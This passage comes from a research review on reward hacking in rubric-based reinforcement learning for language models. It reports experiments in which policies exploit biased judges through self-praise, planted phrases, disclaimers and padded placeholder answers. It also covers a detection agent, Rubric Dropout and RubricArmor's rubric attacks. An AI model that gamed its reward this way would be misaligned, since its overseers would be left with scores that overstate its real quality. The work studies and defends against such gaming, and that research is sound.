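A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The policy trains on the combined score, while the researchers record the two parts separately. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5, so an answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the planted feature earned 0.9.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with four biases, each on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They date its onset to the step at which two measures have both crossed a threshold, namely the gap between biased and clean scores and the frequency of the feature among high-scoring answers. The table gives the onset and the final score on a related benchmark:

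| Training data | What the biased judge rewards | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A specific format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

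Policies trained without a planted bias scored 33.3 on the instruction benchmark and 47.4 on the medical one, compared with 31.7 and 42.8 for the untrained model. In the instruction runs, policies trained with any of the three biases scored lower than the untrained model, but in the medical runs only the policy trained with the self-praise bias did.

The odds ratio measures how often the feature appeared in successful answers compared with unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the ratio is about 0.54. Within each dataset, features with higher ratios led to earlier hacking. A plausible reason is that training first reinforces such a feature because it accompanies good answers, until the policy produces it often enough for the bonus to become the main source of reinforcement. This pattern rests on only six runs.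 If it holds more generally, the biases a policy finds first are the hardest to distinguish from quality.

Most shortcuts spread quickly once hacking began. The format bias was the exception, probably because the small model had difficulty producing the format. It succeeded only 66% of the time when explicitly asked for the format, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus did not make the format spread faster once hacking had begun. The format's share of answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

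The team also built a detection agent that reads prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from the training logs, but cannot see the separate clean and biased scores. Its best version located all six onsets, with an average error of 20 steps, by comparing early and late answers. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. The agent can show that a policy has changed suspiciously, but does not repair the reward. A planted bonus with a single cause may also be easier to detect than the mixture of biases in a real judge.

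### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) tries to prevent the policy from relying on any one criterion. At each training step, it removes a random fraction $f$ of each rubric's criteria from the reward. All answers to the same prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The verifier still judges every criterion, so developers can log all the verdicts.

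The method adds more noise to an advantage that depends on one criterion than to one spread over many. Let $a_k$ be the number of points by which criterion $k$ puts an answer ahead of its group's average. If dropout removes each criterion independently, the variance of the answer's total lead, before rescaling, is

$$\mathrm{Var} = f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2 .$$

Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one on a single criterion and the other on four criteria worth 1 point each. With $f = 0.5$, the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout helps, not as an established explanation.

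They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as a stronger judge on benchmarks outside the training data. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy on difficult HealthBench questions peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score continued to rise, to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for policies of this size, at their peak and on average over steps 400 to 600:

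| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given 67.5, about ten points better than the average late in training with dropout. But developers need a way to find that peak, so dropout is useful when they can't afford a stronger judge during training. The self-internalization gap might be a cheaper way to find it, though the paper does not test using the gap to decide when to stop.

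The improvement was largest on criteria that require substance. For medical criteria about taking the user's context into account, dropping half the criteria raised the share that the stronger judge accepted at step 600 from 31.3% to 44.0%, while the share for communication hardly changed. Without dropout, science answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all reached the length limit.

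Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout raises this to 50% by removing similar criteria together. It further improved scores from the stronger judge in both subjects and at every model size.

POW3R, which puts more weight on the criteria that best distinguish a group's answers, averaged 27.0 late in medical training, compared with 28.2 for the unmodified rubric. This may be because a criterion the policy has just begun to exploit also separates answers well, and so receives more weight.

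### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026), tries to find gaps in a rubric before the policy does. One language model writes a deliberately flawed answer meant to satisfy every criterion. The attack succeeds if the verifier gives the answer full marks and an independent judge confirms that the flaw seriously lowers its quality. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the flawed answer loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no accepted revision.

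With the full method, in which the attacker writes a concrete bad answer, the rubrics chose the better of two answers 77.1% of the time. This fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws. The attacks did more than lengthen the rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

The team then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. With RubricArmor, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 33.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 32.4% for the next best method and 28.9% before training. Without the adjustment, a competing method was slightly ahead, which suggests that RubricArmor's advantage does not come from longer answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Unlike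 both Scale AI studies, they did not report how the verifier's score and a stronger judge's score diverged during training. The method also depends on the attacker finding the same flaws that a policy would, and the quality judge's errors can end up in the revised rubric.

### Is an inspectable reward harder to exploit than an opaque one?

The rubric experiments show that policies exploit readable rewards, but they also exploit opaque ones. To find out whether readability increases or reduces exploitation, researchers would need to train policies against a readable and an opaque reward model of equal accuracy, with the same data and the same limit on drift, and have people judge the results. No published experiment appears to do this for any of the designs in question.

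The closest evidence on training against attribute heads comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues, whose test of ODIN was described earlier. They also averaged the scores of a single-score model and a separate attribute model. When they trained a policy on this average, quality as measured by a larger reward model rose steadily. But when they used the average to choose the best of several answers, it did worse than the single-score model alone, apparently because the attribute model was less accurate.

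Training single-score and attribute heads on one shared network worked better in both tests, even when only the single score was used as the reward. The benefit therefore seems to come from what the network learns from attribute ratings, and a developer could get it with a reward that can't be inspected. The reward models differed in accuracy as well as design, so these tests don't isolate the effect of design.

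*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) tests for over-optimisation with 13 named features by choosing the best of several answers. This can favour answers that the reward model overrates, but it doesn't let a policy learn to produce them over many training steps.

There seems to be no such training comparison for mixtures of experts or for rewards built from sparse features. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find features of a reward model that are associated with reward hacking in reasoning steps, then removes their influence on the score. This could fix known exploits, but it doesn't show whether a policy trained on the corrected score would find others.

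For generative reward models, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that do not. Policies trained with reasoning judges did better according to a stronger judge, but only when the training judges had learned from the stronger judge's reasoning and reasoned at sufficient length. With enough training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge also learned patterns that earned it undeserved high scores from much stronger judges, including GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. The policy experiments with critique-supervised reward models compared generative models with one another, so they do not settle the question either.

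### More targets, or more visible faults?

One view is that dividing a reward into parts gives a policy more to exploit. If each criterion independently had a 5% chance of containing a loophole, a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria would have a 64% chance of containing at least one. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so when answers tie on everything else, exploiting one criterion produces as large an advantage as if it were the whole reward, even though it makes up only a twentieth of it. Generic criteria make exploitation worse because the same shortcut works on many prompts.

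However, this argument compares the rubric with a flawless reward. An opaque reward model may have just as many loopholes, even though it doesn't list where to look for them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) argues the opposite, that dense, unreadable features make ordinary reward models easy to exploit. Neither side has a comparison of readable and opaque reward models at equal accuracy to support its view.

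The other view is that dividing the reward makes exploitation visible and repairable. The evidence that it makes exploitation visible is fairly good. Mahmoud and colleagues could identify which criteria earned false credit, describe the errors, and discover that disclaimers had more than doubled. With a single score, they would have known only that reward and quality had diverged. But they needed stronger judges to see that the credit was false, and the damage from omissions appeared only when those judges graded without the rubric. A developer who watches only the verdicts on each criterion will miss both problems, because those verdicts steadily improve.

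There is less evidence that an exploited reward can be repaired. Better verifiers, dropout and attacks on the rubric all helped to some extent, but reweighting criteria made matters worse. None of these experiments included all the steps of a repair, which are to spot an exploited criterion during training, rewrite it, and check that the policy does not exploit another loophole instead.

Fixing reward hacking may not require a readable reward, either. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains two networks: a policy that finds exploits in a frozen, single-score reward model, and an auditor that learns to recognise those exploits from the reward model's internal activations. During the main training, the auditor reduces the reward for answers that look like exploits. However, the auditor's decisions would themselves need explaining, unlike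 a written criterion.
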